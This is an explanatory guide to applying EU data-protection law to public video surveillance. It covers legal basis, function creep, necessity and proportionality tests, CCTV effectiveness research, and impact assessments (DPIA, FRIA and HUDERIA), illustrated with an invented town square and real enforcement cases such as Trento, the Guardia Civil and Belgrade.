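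In January 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two research projects. One of them, Marvel, used footage from cameras installed for urban security, along with sound from microphones placed for the project, as ANCE's *Garante; NO all'intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024) reports. The other, Protector, concerned the safety of places of worship. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, both projects had EU funding and aimed to develop technology for detecting crime in cities. A third project drew no penalty because no data processing had begun. A council question published by the Comune di Trento (2025) highlights the lack of a suitable legal basis among the violations.

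### How purposes widen

In Trento, an additional user began using the existing cameras for a different purpose. The EDPS calls this "function creep" and adds that a broad statement of purpose does not justify unspecified later uses. Operators are often tempted to reuse footage for traffic enforcement. Enforcement Tracker's *Comune di Mazara del Vallo* (2026) lists a €4,000 fine in February 2026 for an Italian town that had used video surveillance to enforce traffic rules without a sufficient legal basis.

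A change in how footage is used usually shows up first in the logs. The EDPB expects controllers to log what users do with the system and to review the logs regularly. Suppose that staff opened recordings from the invented square 60 times in the first three months: 31 times for bicycle thefts, nine for assaults, 14 for badly parked taxis and six for complaints about the cleaners. The taxi and cleaner viewings, a third of the total, served purposes that the town never wrote down. The reviewer can only see this if staff have to enter a reason for each viewing. The EDPS also recommends a register of transfers and disclosures, which would show if someone new had begun to receive footage regularly.

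Contracts are also worth checking for reuse of footage. A clause that lets the supplier use recordings "to improve its products" gives the supplier a purpose of its own. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides on purposes becomes a controller for that processing. A contract amendment that adds user accounts for the parking department deserves the same attention.

Software settings can change without any contract. The EDPB tells controllers to avoid functions they do not need, such as unlimited camera movement, zoom, sound recording and analysis, and to switch off any that come with the system. In 2003, the Council of Europe asked operators to prevent unnecessary indexing and matching of images. An update that makes the archive searchable by clothing would go against that advice even if nobody had yet run a search. Further conditions also apply to such functions. After each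 update, someone should compare the active functions with the written purposes.

If the review shows that the town wants to police the taxi rank, the town must write that purpose down, find a legal basis for it and tell the public before anyone opens a recording for it.

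## Testing necessity and proportionality

Each camera needs a specific purpose and a law that permits filming, and the filming must also be necessary and proportionate. Filming is necessary if it helps achieve its aim and no less intrusive measure would work as well. A necessary measure is proportionate if its benefit justifies the interference with people's rights.

### Four questions in order

The EDPS gives the most detailed instructions in *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) and in its guidelines on proportionality (2019). It wrote both for people who draft EU legislation, but a town council can ask the same questions about video surveillance of a square.

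1. Legitimate aim: does the filming serve an aim that the law recognises, and is there a real problem behind it?
2. Suitability: can cameras help to solve that problem?
3. Least intrusive means: would another measure, or several together, work about as well with less intrusion?
4. Balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to the rights of the people filmed?

Under the EDPS's test, a measure that is unsuitable or is not the least intrusive means is unnecessary, and there is no need to weigh its benefits against its interference with rights. The drafter must change the measure or drop it. The order matters because a planner who starts with the weighing may let the seriousness of assault justify cameras that do nothing about assaults. The EDPS acknowledges that the questions overlap and that people sometimes consider them together or in reverse order.

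Before these four tests, the EDPS asks whether a law provides for the measure and whether the measure leaves the essence of the right intact. The essence requirement seldom decides cases about cameras because it concerns measures that empty a right of its content, such as a law giving public authorities general access to what people write in electronic messages.

### What "strictly necessary" adds

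The Strasbourg court takes the Convention's phrase "necessary in a democratic society" to mean that an interference must meet a "pressing social need". It leaves national authorities some room for judgement, which it calls their margin of appreciation. The court applied this test in *Glukhin v Russia*, a case about face recognition. The EDPS explains that, for a social need to be "pressing", the problem must be both real and critical for the functioning of society.

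Article 52(1) of the Charter does not mention a democratic society, but requires that a limitation "genuinely meet" its aim. The EDPS sees little difference between this test and the Convention's, because democracy is one of the EU's founding values and the Charter's right to private life has at least the same scope as the Convention's.

The Charter also reaches further because it contains a separate right to data protection. Any processing of personal data that a law provides for is in principle a limitation on that right and needs justifying, whereas in *Peck* the Strasbourg court did not count mere watching as an interference.

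The Court of Justice also applies a stricter standard. It accepts limits on data protection "only in so far as is strictly necessary" in every field, commercial or police, whereas the Strasbourg court reserves strict necessity for certain contexts, such as secret surveillance. A planner therefore has to show more than that cameras would be useful, convenient or cheap. Each part of the plan also has to pass the test separately, so a town might justify a camera but not its operating hours or storage period.

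### Proving a real and present problem

The EDPB wrote its rules on evidence for controllers who rely on legitimate interest, which the town cannot use as its basis for filming the square. The town must still prove much the same thing, because the EDPS expects public measures to rest on verifiable facts or statistics.

According to the EDPB, a problem used to justify cameras must exist now and not be speculative. It advises controllers to record the date and manner of each incident, the financial loss and any criminal charges, and to reassess the need for cameras periodically, for instance once a year. Someone opening a new shop may cite vandalism in neighbouring shops as a justification, but not national or general crime statistics without an analysis of the area or the dangers to that shop. The EDPB also accepts imminent danger as a justification in places such as banks, jewellers' shops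 and petrol stations.

The EDPS made a similar objection in 2011 to a proposal for collecting air passengers' data. The Commission had cited 14,000 criminal offences per 100,000 inhabitants, a figure that covered crimes of every kind, although the measure was aimed at terrorism and serious transnational crime. The invented town would make the same mistake if it justified its night cameras with "168 incidents on the square", because 120 of those were bicycle thefts.

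In *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), the CJEU considered how much harm must already have happened to justify video surveillance. The co-owners of a Romanian block of flats had voted to install three cameras covering the front of the building, the ground-floor hallway and the lift. Vandals had damaged the lift many times, and thieves had broken into flats even after the owners' association installed an intercom and magnetic-card entry. One owner, TK, went to court to have the cameras removed.

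The Court held that the association's interest in security had to be "present and effective" when it processed the data, not hypothetical. But a controller does not necessarily have to show earlier harm to people or property. The EDPB's guidelines, adopted seven weeks later, seem stricter because they require a "real-life situation of distress", such as past damage or serious incidents. Their example of the new shop narrows the difference, because it shows that harm nearby can prove a present danger. The town has 48 recorded assaults, so it meets either standard. A town planning cameras for a station that has not yet opened would have to rely on evidence from comparable places close by.

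### Whether cameras reduce crime

The largest body of evidence on suitability is in *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018), a review of 80 studies for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention. Piza, Welsh and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations and republished the results in an article, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019). Each evaluation had to compare crime before and after the cameras were installed, in both the area with cameras and a control area without them.

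The pooled relative effect was 1.14, where 1 means no difference and higher values mean a better result for areas with cameras. If crime in the control area stays at 100 offences, 1.14 corresponds to about 88 in the area with cameras. SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018) gave the reduction as 13%. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) used another conversion and gave 10%, and it also includes the results that make up the average.

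| Group of evaluations | Number | Relative effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 1.14 | Yes |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 | Yes |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 | Yes |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | Yes |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | No |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 | No |
| Cameras with no other measure | 36 | 1.08 | No, narrowly |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 | Yes |

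The case for cameras in the square is weak. The town's more serious problem is violence, which Gaffney and colleagues estimated that cameras reduce by about 4%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The location also weakens the case. SecurityWorldMarket reported significant crime reductions in car parks and residential areas, but not in city centres or on public transport. City centres accounted for 33 of the 76 evaluations, so they are well studied. Piza's team found a 17% reduction there only when it pooled the best result from each study, which gives an upper bound. Piza advised cities with a violence problem to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

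Schemes in which someone watched live pictures had a clearly larger relative effect (1.17) than schemes that only recorded (1.02). But operators also need a way to respond to what they see. Gaffney and colleagues also summarise a 2005 study of 13 English schemes by Gill and Spriggs, in which control-room staff often had no direct line to the police. When they saw a crime, they could only dial 999, where their calls got no priority. Several schemes had chosen camera positions by day and then got poor pictures at night, and leaves blocked the view in summer from some positions chosen in winter.

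POP Center's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* notes that crime moved to nearby areas, as critics of cameras often argue it does, in only 6 of the 50 studies that could show this. In 15, the benefit spread to nearby areas. The page also lists a 2017 review by Alexandrie of seven randomised or natural experiments, which reported 24–28% less crime on public streets and in urban subway stations. Those designs are better at separating the effect of cameras from other changes, but there were only seven studies and most of the reduction was in property crime.

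More recent work has mostly re-examined the same material. According to the POP Center, a 2020 article also based on 76 studies found the largest reductions where security personnel operated the cameras. Gaffney and colleagues considered the 2019 review the best evidence available, but rated its methods "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it did not assess the individual studies for bias. They also noted that results varied far more between schemes than chance would explain. The 13% average therefore predicts little about any one square. The Victorian Government in Australia read the review as advising against cameras in town centres unless they are part of a wider set of measures or crime is a significant problem.

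These studies measure prevention, but the town's stated purpose for cameras 1 and 2 at the bicycle racks is to help the police identify people. To show how often recordings do this, the town needs other evidence, such as how many bicycle thieves the local police have traced from footage elsewhere.

### Lighting, hours and cameras on the square

In TK, the CJEU asked whether the owners could "reasonably" achieve the same security just as effectively by less restrictive means. It noted that they had tried card entry first and that the cameras covered only the common parts and the approach to the building. It added that a controller must examine, for example, whether filming only at night or outside working hours would be enough, and must block or obscure images of areas that do not need surveillance.

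The EDPB lists alternatives that can work as well as cameras against theft and vandalism, including fences, patrols, gatekeepers, security locks and better lighting. The EDPS would not let a town reject an alternative at the necessity stage merely because it costs more, and considers cost under proportionality instead. The Court's word "reasonably" seems to allow a little more latitude on cost. This matters to a small town, because two guards patrolling from 22:00 to 04:00 every night would work 4,380 hours a year, against 2,190 for one person watching screens.

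In *Effectiveness of Street Lighting in Preventing Crime in Public Places*, Welsh, Farrington and Douglas (2022) pooled 17 studies and found 14% less crime in areas with improved street lighting than in control areas. Property crime fell by 12%, but violent crime did not fall significantly. The reduction was 18% in studies that counted crime by day and night, and a statistically insignificant 3% in those that counted only night-time crime. The researchers suspect that lighting works more by increasing community pride and informal social control than by exposing offenders.

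At the bicycle racks, a 12% reduction from lighting would mean about 14 fewer thefts a year, while the camera review's figure for property crime would mean about 17. The difference is well within the uncertainty of both estimates, and lighting does not record people. Secure bicycle parking addresses theft more directly than either. Until the town has tried lighting and secure parking or can show why they would fail, cameras 1 and 2 are not strictly necessary.

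Filming to prevent assaults is harder to justify, since neither review found a reliable effect on violence. The hours of filming still make a large difference. The table assumes that the cameras film everyone who crosses the square and prevent the same share of assaults at any hour. It counts crossings, so a commuter who crosses twice a day counts twice.

| | Round the clock | 22:00 to 04:00 only | The other 18 hours |
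|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings filmed in a year | 7,300,000 | 365,000 | 6,935,000 |
| Assaults in those hours | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Assaults prevented if cameras stop 13% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Crossings filmed per assault prevented, at 13% | 1,170,000 | 78,000 | 4,450,000 |
| Crossings filmed per assault prevented, at 4% | 3,800,000 | 253,000 | 14,400,000 |

Filming only at night covers 75% of the assaults and 5% of the crossings. Filming the remaining hours as well would record about 4.4 million crossings for each further assault prevented, even on the generous estimate (last column).

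The 78,000 figure is not reliable enough to use as a forecast, because the 13% is for all crime and the statistical range for violence runs from about 14% fewer offences to about 5% more. At the unfavourable end of that range, the cameras prevent no violence and the ratio is meaningless. The comparison between the columns is much more reliable because it assumes only that cameras work about equally well at all hours. Cameras would have to be 57 times less effective at night for the other 18 hours to prevent as many assaults per crossing filmed. Poor night pictures are a known problem, but they do not reduce effectiveness by that much.

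The town will not be able to check the estimate against its own crime figures after a year, either. A count of 36 assaults can easily change by six from one year to the next by chance, and the hoped-for reduction is fewer than five. Towns also tend to buy cameras after a bad year, and the next year is often better anyway. The control room's log is more useful for judging cameras 3 to 6, because it can show how often an operator called the police to an assault, how quickly they came, and whether investigators used the recording.

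The town's stated purpose for those cameras is both to call for help and to preserve evidence. For evidence alone, the EDPB suggests a "black box" system, which records footage, erases it automatically and is viewed only if there is an incident. It notes that constant live viewing can be more intrusive, and that security staff on the spot could step in immediately. If the town wants both live viewing and recording, it must justify each. It could at least staff live viewing for six hours a night, whereas round-the-clock viewing would take four times as many hours.

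Better lighting should still come first. It intrudes on nobody's privacy, night cameras need it, and Piza and colleagues found larger effects where cameras were combined with several other measures. If the assaults continue after the town improves the lighting, it will have a stronger case for four cameras at night.

### Weighing the intrusion

Suppose the town reaches that point. Four cameras filming from 22:00 to 04:00 must still pass the balance. The EDPB tells controllers to judge how intense the intrusion is, and names several things to look at:

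- the kind and amount of information the cameras collect
- the size of the area
- the number of people filmed, in absolute terms or as a share of the population
- the situation they are in and their own interests
- the alternatives
- what the controller does with the images

It insists on a fresh assessment each time. A council that copies the conclusions of a neighbouring town has not done one.

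The assessment depends heavily on the setting. The EDPB treats a remote radio mast differently from a pedestrian zone or shopping mall. It says people can expect not to be monitored where they relax, stay or talk, such as at restaurant tables and in parks and sitting areas, while a bank customer may well expect a camera at the cash machine. This is a further reason not to film the café terrace or the fountain. People at the night-bus stop and the taxi rank also wait and talk, so the town cannot treat them as mere passers-by.

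Expectations are judged by what an objective third party would expect in that situation, and the EDPB gives signs no weight in that judgment. It does not explain why, but if a notice could create the expectation, a controller could make any filming acceptable by announcing it, and the people with the most to lose would have to avoid the place or accept being filmed. Signs are still compulsory for other reasons.

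In TK the Court added that the balance depends on how sensitive the data are, how many people can see them and how. Giving ten council employees remote access would therefore count against the town more than limiting access to two operators in a locked room.

The EDPB example closest to the square is a private car park with repeated thefts from cars. The operator may film when thefts occur, because the monitoring is limited, people do not go there for recreation, and they benefit from the protection. The night cameras share some of these features. Between 22:00 and 04:00 there is roughly one assault per 10,000 crossings, compared with one per 578,000 during the rest of the day, so the people filmed at night have far more reason to want protection. However, the town lacks good evidence that the cameras provide it.

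The permissible level of intrusion also depends on the importance of the aim. In *Ministerio Fiscal*, a 2018 case about a stolen wallet and phone, the Court of Justice let police seek the names of people who had activated SIM cards in the phone. The offence was not serious, but the intrusion was slight. By the same reasoning, ordinary theft can justify a small intrusion but not a large one, and assault can justify more than theft.

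If a measure is not proportionate, a quick guide by the EDPS (2020) suggests safeguards that might make it so, such as collecting less data and setting an expiry date. The council could approve the night cameras for only one year, so that they are switched off unless it reviews the control room's log and votes to renew them. The town would document this in its impact assessment.

### Whether the balance binds anyone

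Sceptics can point to TK, in which the CJEU listed factors without saying how much weight each one carries, remarked that the association seemed to have taken proportionality into account, and sent the case back to the Romanian court to decide. *The CJEU is Always Watching*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, described the Court as "broadly content" with those who carry out surveillance. In practice, the first to weigh the factors is the controller, which wants the cameras. Industry has also complained about vagueness, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019) described uncertainty for businesses, particularly smaller ones.

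Much of this criticism is fair when applied to balancing alone, but it is weaker against the whole test, because necessity depends on facts that an outsider can check. The Court of Justice struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive in 2014 because its rules on keeping everyone's communications records went beyond what was strictly necessary. In *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, the lawmakers had not considered narrower forms of publication. For the square, the necessity test rules out the cameras at the racks for now and 18 hours of filming a day, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give a commuter's privacy.

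Courts and regulators have also decided cases on this balance alone. In *M.K. v France* the Strasbourg court condemned rules that let the state keep the fingerprints of people suspected but never convicted, because the rules did not strike a fair balance. In *Peck* the deciding issue was disproportionate disclosure. BDK Advokati's *Sweden* describes a case in which the supervisory authority accepted that a landlord had a legitimate interest in protecting tenants and property, but the landlord still could not use cameras against a disruptive neighbour.

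The tests leave some room for judgment. Two conscientious councils could weigh the same weak evidence for four night cameras and reach opposite decisions, and a court might uphold both. The law can require councils to use real figures and consider the alternatives, and an authority can punish a council that did neither.

### Many small systems, one large intrusion

Another criticism is that the test leaves out the combined effect of separate systems. Suppose that a commuter in the invented town passes ten cameras under seven controllers: four run by the town, one at the station entrance, one at a cash machine, three in shop doorways and one on the bus. Each controller can truthfully say that its own system is small. No one is responsible for the whole journey being on film, although this is the loss of anonymity that the EDPB warns about.

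The EDPS wants lawmakers to examine how well existing measures work before adding new ones, and says that if they skip this step, they have not duly performed the proportionality test. EDRi (2019), a network of digital-rights organisations, used blunter wording in its comments on the draft, under which a new measure would fail the test without that examination. The EDPS applied the idea in 2016, when it asked for an assessment of a planned database of travellers crossing the EU's borders, both on its own and together with existing large databases. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2010, when it told the legislature to take account of all existing data collections before ordering new ones.

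These answers suit a legislature, which can see and change the whole set of measures, but not a shopkeeper, who can do neither and has no duty to find out how many cameras the neighbours run. Courts do not always add up impacts either. In *Bridges*, a British case on police face recognition, the Court of Appeal refused to give a slight impact on each person more weight because it affected many people. The EDPB, by contrast, expressly takes the number of people filmed into account.

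The criticism is therefore valid for the test as controllers now apply it, and only legislation could fully address it, for example by requiring a public register of cameras or limiting the number in each district. A town can still address part of it. Before approving cameras 3 to 6, it can map every camera that already covers the square and ask what each new one would add. If the railway company's camera already records the path to the taxi rank, it may be enough for police to request that recording after an assault, and the town could drop one of its four proposed cameras.

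## Carrying out the impact assessment

The town's evidence for filming at night and its reasons for dropping most of the 12 cameras belong in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller uses it to describe and justify the processing, identify who could be harmed and how, and decide whether to go ahead.

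The town should start the impact assessment before it buys anything. The EDPB expects a controller that buys a commercial camera system to include its data-protection requirements in the purchase specification, and the town cannot know what to require until it has assessed the risks.

### When a DPIA is compulsory

Article 35(3) of the GDPR lists three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA. Point (c), systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale, covers most public cameras.

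The square is publicly accessible, and filming it every night is systematic. Scale is harder to judge because the GDPR does not define "large scale". In its 2017 guidelines on impact assessment, the Article 29 Working Party recommended considering the number of people, the amount of data, and the duration and geographic area of the processing. The town's first plan would have filmed 7.3 million crossings a year, which is a large number under any interpretation. The reduced plan, with four cameras running from 22:00 to 04:00, would film 365,000 crossings a year in one small place, and a lawyer could argue that this is not large scale.

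The town would still need to carry out an assessment even if it won that argument. The Working Party also listed nine criteria for likely high risk and advised that processing that meets two of them needs a DPIA in most cases. The same nine appear in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a common form for recording an assessment.

| Criterion | Four night cameras on the square |
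|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | No, as long as no software analyses the images |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | No |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data, including data on offences | Yes, because the town wants recordings of assaults |
| Large scale | Arguable |
| Matching or combining datasets | No, unless the town links the footage to other records |
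| Vulnerable people | Yes, including children and people who sleep at the station |
| New technology | No, for ordinary cameras |
| Processing that stops people exercising a right or using a service | No, although nobody can catch a night bus without being on film |

The plan clearly meets three criteria, so the town needs a DPIA whatever "large scale" means.

Each supervisory authority must also publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA in its country. Ireland's list includes systematically monitoring, tracking or observing people's location or behaviour, regardless of scale. The European Commission has proposed replacing the national lists with a single one that the EDPB would prepare and the Commission would adopt. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, the EDPB and the EDPS want the EDPB to approve the list as well as prepare it. The reform is still under negotiation,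 so the town must use its national list for now.

For police cameras, Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a DPIA when processing is likely to result in a high risk, in particular if it uses new technologies. The article does not list cases that always require one. The DPIA must contain a general description of the processing, the risks, and the measures to deal with them, which is less than the GDPR requires.

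Article 35(10) of the GDPR exempts a town that films under a specific law from carrying out its own impact assessment, but only if the legislature carried out a general impact assessment when it passed the law. Member states may still require a separate one. The town should ask to see the legislature's assessment before relying on the exemption.

### The Guardia Civil's stun guns

Spain's Guardia Civil, a national police force, made a similar argument and lost. It had issued officers stun guns with built-in video cameras. In September 2023 the Unified Association of Civil Guards, which represents some of its officers, complained to the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD. The AEPD signed its decision on 8 July 2025, and apd.cat's *The AEPD fines the Guardia Civil for deploying electric stun guns* (2026) reported it the following April. Despite its headline, the report gives no amount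 for a fine.

The AEPD held that the Guardia Civil should have carried out a DPIA before deploying the devices. The devices were a new technology in policing, were in use in every province and recorded data linked to crimes. They might also capture health data or film minors, people with disabilities and victims of gender-based violence.

The force replied that it needed no DPIA because the processing followed from a legal obligation. The AEPD rejected this argument because the exemption applies only where a complete assessment already exists. The force also called the procedure "costly" and appealed to a "principle of economy of means". It had still not done the assessment when the two-year investigation ended, and the AEPD gave it six months to do so. That period would have expired by April 2026, when the officers' association was demanding to know whether the assessment existed, who had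 written it and when.

The decision found a second infringement, in the force's public register of processing. The register listed a one-month storage period for all recordings, but the force kept those linked to investigations or court cases for longer. The town's first plan has the same gap, since it specifies 30 days and does not mention clips the control room saves for the police. Filling in the EDPB's template should expose this kind of mistake, because the template has a separate line for each kind of data, with the storage period and the reason for it.

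### What the document must contain

Article 35(7) of the GDPR sets the minimum contents of an impact assessment: a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks to people, and the measures that will address those risks. Controllers have recorded these in very different formats. The EDPB adopted a template in March 2026 to make the formats more consistent, and invited comments until 9 June. After the consultation, the national authorities will adopt the template as their only standard or align their own templates with it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). Controllers do not have to use it and may choose their own method of assessing risk.

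The assessment starts with a description, which for the square should include a plan of the four camera views, the filming hours, the names of the contractors, and the route of the images from camera to deletion, including everyone who can see them. The template also has a field for what the assessment leaves out and why. If the town leaves out the police's use of the clips, it should say that the police must assess that use themselves.

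Under necessity, the town can enter the results it already has: the incident figures by place and hour, the research on cameras and violence, and what happened when it improved the lighting. A bare statement that the cameras are necessary is not enough. The guide to the form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), tells controllers to provide evidence on the alternatives they considered and how effective each was.

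Users of the form must set out the impact on people before they assess necessity. CEDPO, a confederation of data-protection officers' associations, said in its *EDPB DPIA Consultation Response* (2026) that some may find this order counterintuitive, and warned that business teams may find parts of the form redundant or needlessly complex. The complaint about complexity is fair for a small town. The order is easier to defend, because nobody can pick the least intrusive option without first knowing how intrusive each one is.

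The controller must state whether each safeguard is planned, partly implemented or implemented. The EDPB reserves "implemented" for measures with evidence that they work in live operation. If a town has a written rule that operators must give a reason for each viewing, but its software does not yet enforce this, the rule is at most partly implemented.

### A risk register for the square

The EDPB distinguishes between harm that arises even when everyone follows the rules and harm that arises when something goes wrong. Planners tend to concentrate on accidents and attacks, such as a hacked recorder, and miss the effects of a system that works as designed. For accidents and attacks, the controller must consider at least unauthorised access, unwanted changes to data and loss of data.

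A common method is to multiply a score for likelihood by a score for severity. Suppose the town in the invented example scores each from 1 to 4 and treats a product of 8 or more as too high. The table shows three of the town's entries and, in the last row, a weak entry that adds nothing to an assessment.

| Harm | Who | Likelihood | Severity | Measure | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
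| The cameras film people asleep by the night-bus stop for hours every night | Homeless people | 4 | 2 | Mask the recess where they sleep; forbid operators to follow anyone without a suspected assault | 2 × 2 = 4. People who leave the recess are still on film |
| A clip of someone in distress reaches the press or social media | Anyone who suffers an assault or a crisis on the square | 2 | 4 | Two people approve every export; no phones in the control room; no footage for publicity | 1 × 4 = 4. Unlikely, but just as harmful if it happens |
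| Police stop the wrong person because of a poor night picture | People who resemble the attacker in build, clothing or skin colour | 3 | 3 | Test the pictures at night before launch; send the police the whole sequence with a note on its quality | 2 × 3 = 6. Officers and witnesses can still make mistakes |
| *Weak entry:* "Data breach" | "The public" | "Low" | "Low" | "Staff will follow the privacy policy" | "None" |

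Nobody could check the weak entry. It does not describe an event, so its likelihood is meaningless. It also lists a policy as a control and records no remaining risk, although some risk always remains while the town holds recordings. The entry on leaked clips describes a particular event and lists measures that an inspector can look for in the control room.

The entry on sleepers shows why counting crossings is not enough. Someone walking past the bus stop is on film for a minute, but someone who sleeps there from 22:00 to 04:00 is on film for 360. The town's yearly total of 365,000 crossings would not show this difference.

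The scores are rough judgements. The risk to the sleepers and the risk from the leaked clip both start at 8, although the first is a small intrusion that happens every night and the second is a rare event that could ruin someone's life. The EDPB warns that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even when it is unlikely, so the town should not rely only on likelihood multiplied by severity. An official can also halve a risk on paper just by changing its likelihood from 2 to 1, so the reasons for such a change deserve more scrutiny than the number.

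### Advice, outside views and the decision

Every public authority must have a data protection officer (DPO), who advises it on data-protection law and monitors its compliance. Small towns may share one. The controller must seek the DPO's advice on the DPIA, and the template has spaces for the advice and for what the controller did about it. The DPO does not take the decision. If the mayor goes ahead against the DPO's advice, the DPIA should explain why.

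The controller must also seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". A reluctant controller could use this wording to avoid consultation, but the EDPB's template requires an explanation from anyone who consults nobody. For the square, the town could consult a passengers' association, the taxi drivers, the staff who close the café and a charity that works with homeless people. The charity might object to the cameras at the bus stop, or it might say that some people who sleep there fear attack and would rather be filmed. In the second case, the town should reconsider the mask.

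The EDPB's template offers four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the supervisory authority, approve, or approve on conditions. The town could reject cameras 1, 2 and 7 to 12. It could approve cameras 3 to 6 for one year, provided that the night pictures pass a test and that assaults continue after it improves the lighting. A responsible official must formally approve the assessment.

If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before filming starts. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more in complex cases, so a town that expects a consultation should allow more than three months. For police systems, the directive allows six weeks, with a possible one-month extension. National law may also require consultation about tasks in the public interest, whatever the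 risk. None of the three entries above leaves the town with a high risk, so it would have to consult only if national law requires it.

The controller must review the DPIA after launch, at least when the risk changes. The EDPB includes changes in risk that come from the surrounding circumstances as well as from the processing. On the square, the town would need to review its DPIA if the railway company began running trains all night, if the police asked for a live feed, or if a software update made the recordings searchable.

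### The assessment for Belgrade's cameras

Serbia's data-protection law also requires impact assessments, and its interior ministry produced one in 2019 for a plan to install face recognition cameras across Belgrade. The web page of Huawei, the supplier, described 1,000 cameras at 800 locations. This account, from *On the Application of Biometric Surveillance* (Martinović and Adamović, 2023), comes from the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the system.

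Serbia's data-protection commissioner found that the assessment met neither the formal nor the substantive legal requirements. It lacked a concrete purpose based on established facts, and the ministry had not shown that indiscriminate surveillance of the city was necessary. In March 2020 the ministry submitted a second version, which also failed. It showed that the system would detect the face of everyone who walked through a filmed area and that the police would use it for profiling, but did not explain what the profiling involved.

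Despite the commissioner's objections, the cameras' biggest rollout came in 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown. The ministry had more trouble obtaining a law to cover the recognition software. It published a draft in September 2021 and withdrew it within days. In late 2022 it tried again with another version of the assessment and two draft laws, which would have let the police extract residents' biometric data and keep it for 72 hours. The government withdrew both drafts by the end of the year.

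Martinović and Adamović, who are campaigners and so not neutral on the matter, credit the second withdrawal to civil-society groups, with help from members of the European Parliament. Still, the ministry's assessments gave critics something specific to challenge by stating in writing what the system would do to passers-by.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some controllers whose cameras use AI must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Article 27 of the AI Act requires bodies governed by public law and private companies that provide public services to complete a FRIA before they first use a high-risk system of the kinds listed in Annex III, apart from systems for critical infrastructure.

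The duty to carry out a FRIA starts on 2 December 2027, with the other Annex III rules. On the square, software that recognised faces at a distance would trigger it, but ordinary cameras and people counting would not. A private shop that installed the same software to look for thieves would need a DPIA but normally not a FRIA.

Article 27 lists six things the FRIA must contain. Suppose the town already has a DPIA for cameras 3 to 6 and wants to add recognition software.

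| Required content | What the town must add to its DPIA |
|---|---|
| How and where it will use the system | What an operator does after an alert |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Nothing, if the hours stay the same |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Any groups for whom the software makes more mistakes |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Risks that emerge from the supplier's information, such as errors in poor light |
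| Human oversight | Who checks each alert, with what training, and with what power to ignore it |
| What happens if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Where a person whom police stopped by mistake can complain, and who can switch the software off |

The town must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, on a form that the EU's AI Office has to develop. It must update the FRIA when the information in it changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on one carried out by the supplier. But a supplier's general assessment would contain little about the people who use this square at night, so the town would be unwise to rely on one.

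A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, allows the town to cite passages of its data protection impact assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), or to copy them into it. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warned that this could become a shortcut that narrows the FRIA to data-protection risks. ECNL, a European centre that works on civil society law, was less concerned in its *AI Omnibus*. It said that it had recommended cross-references itself, and that users of AI must still assess fundamental rights as a whole.

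EDRi's fear is reasonable, although the law does not require a DPIA to be narrow. The GDPR refers to risks to "rights and freedoms", which the Working Party took to include free speech, free movement and freedom from discrimination. A thorough DPIA can therefore support most of a FRIA, but if the town copied one that covered only hackers and lost recordings, its FRIA would not address discrimination.

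Guidance on method is still developing. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traced the origins of the duty to carry out this assessment and proposed elements for a model template.

### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's method for assessing AI systems, HUDERIA, covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024 to support a new treaty on AI. The method is not binding, and governments and companies can use it for any AI system, however the EU classifies it.

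HUDERIA has four parts. Users first analyse the context to decide whether the system needs a full assessment. They then involve the people it may affect, assess the risks and their impact, and plan how to reduce the harm and give people a remedy. They repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

HUDERIA differs most clearly from EU law in making participation a separate stage. The GDPR requires participation "where appropriate", and Article 27 of the AI Act does not mention it. HUDERIA also divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility, and considers probability alongside them. Adding reversibility would improve the town's register, because police can release someone they stopped by mistake and apologise, but the town cannot recall a clip once thousands of people have copied it.

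A town that has completed a DPIA and a FRIA would gain little from a full HUDERIA assessment as well. It could use HUDERIA to plan the consultation, on which the EU texts offer the least guidance, and to consider effects on public life, such as whether people would still hold vigils or demonstrations on the square.

### Whether assessments change plans

Many critics regard impact assessments as paperwork that officials write after the decision. The Guardia Civil's conduct supports this view, since the force used the devices for more than two years without a DPIA and offered one only if the authority asked. In Belgrade, the ministry went ahead with the cameras after two unfavourable opinions. In the British *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found fault with the police's assessment of face recognition.

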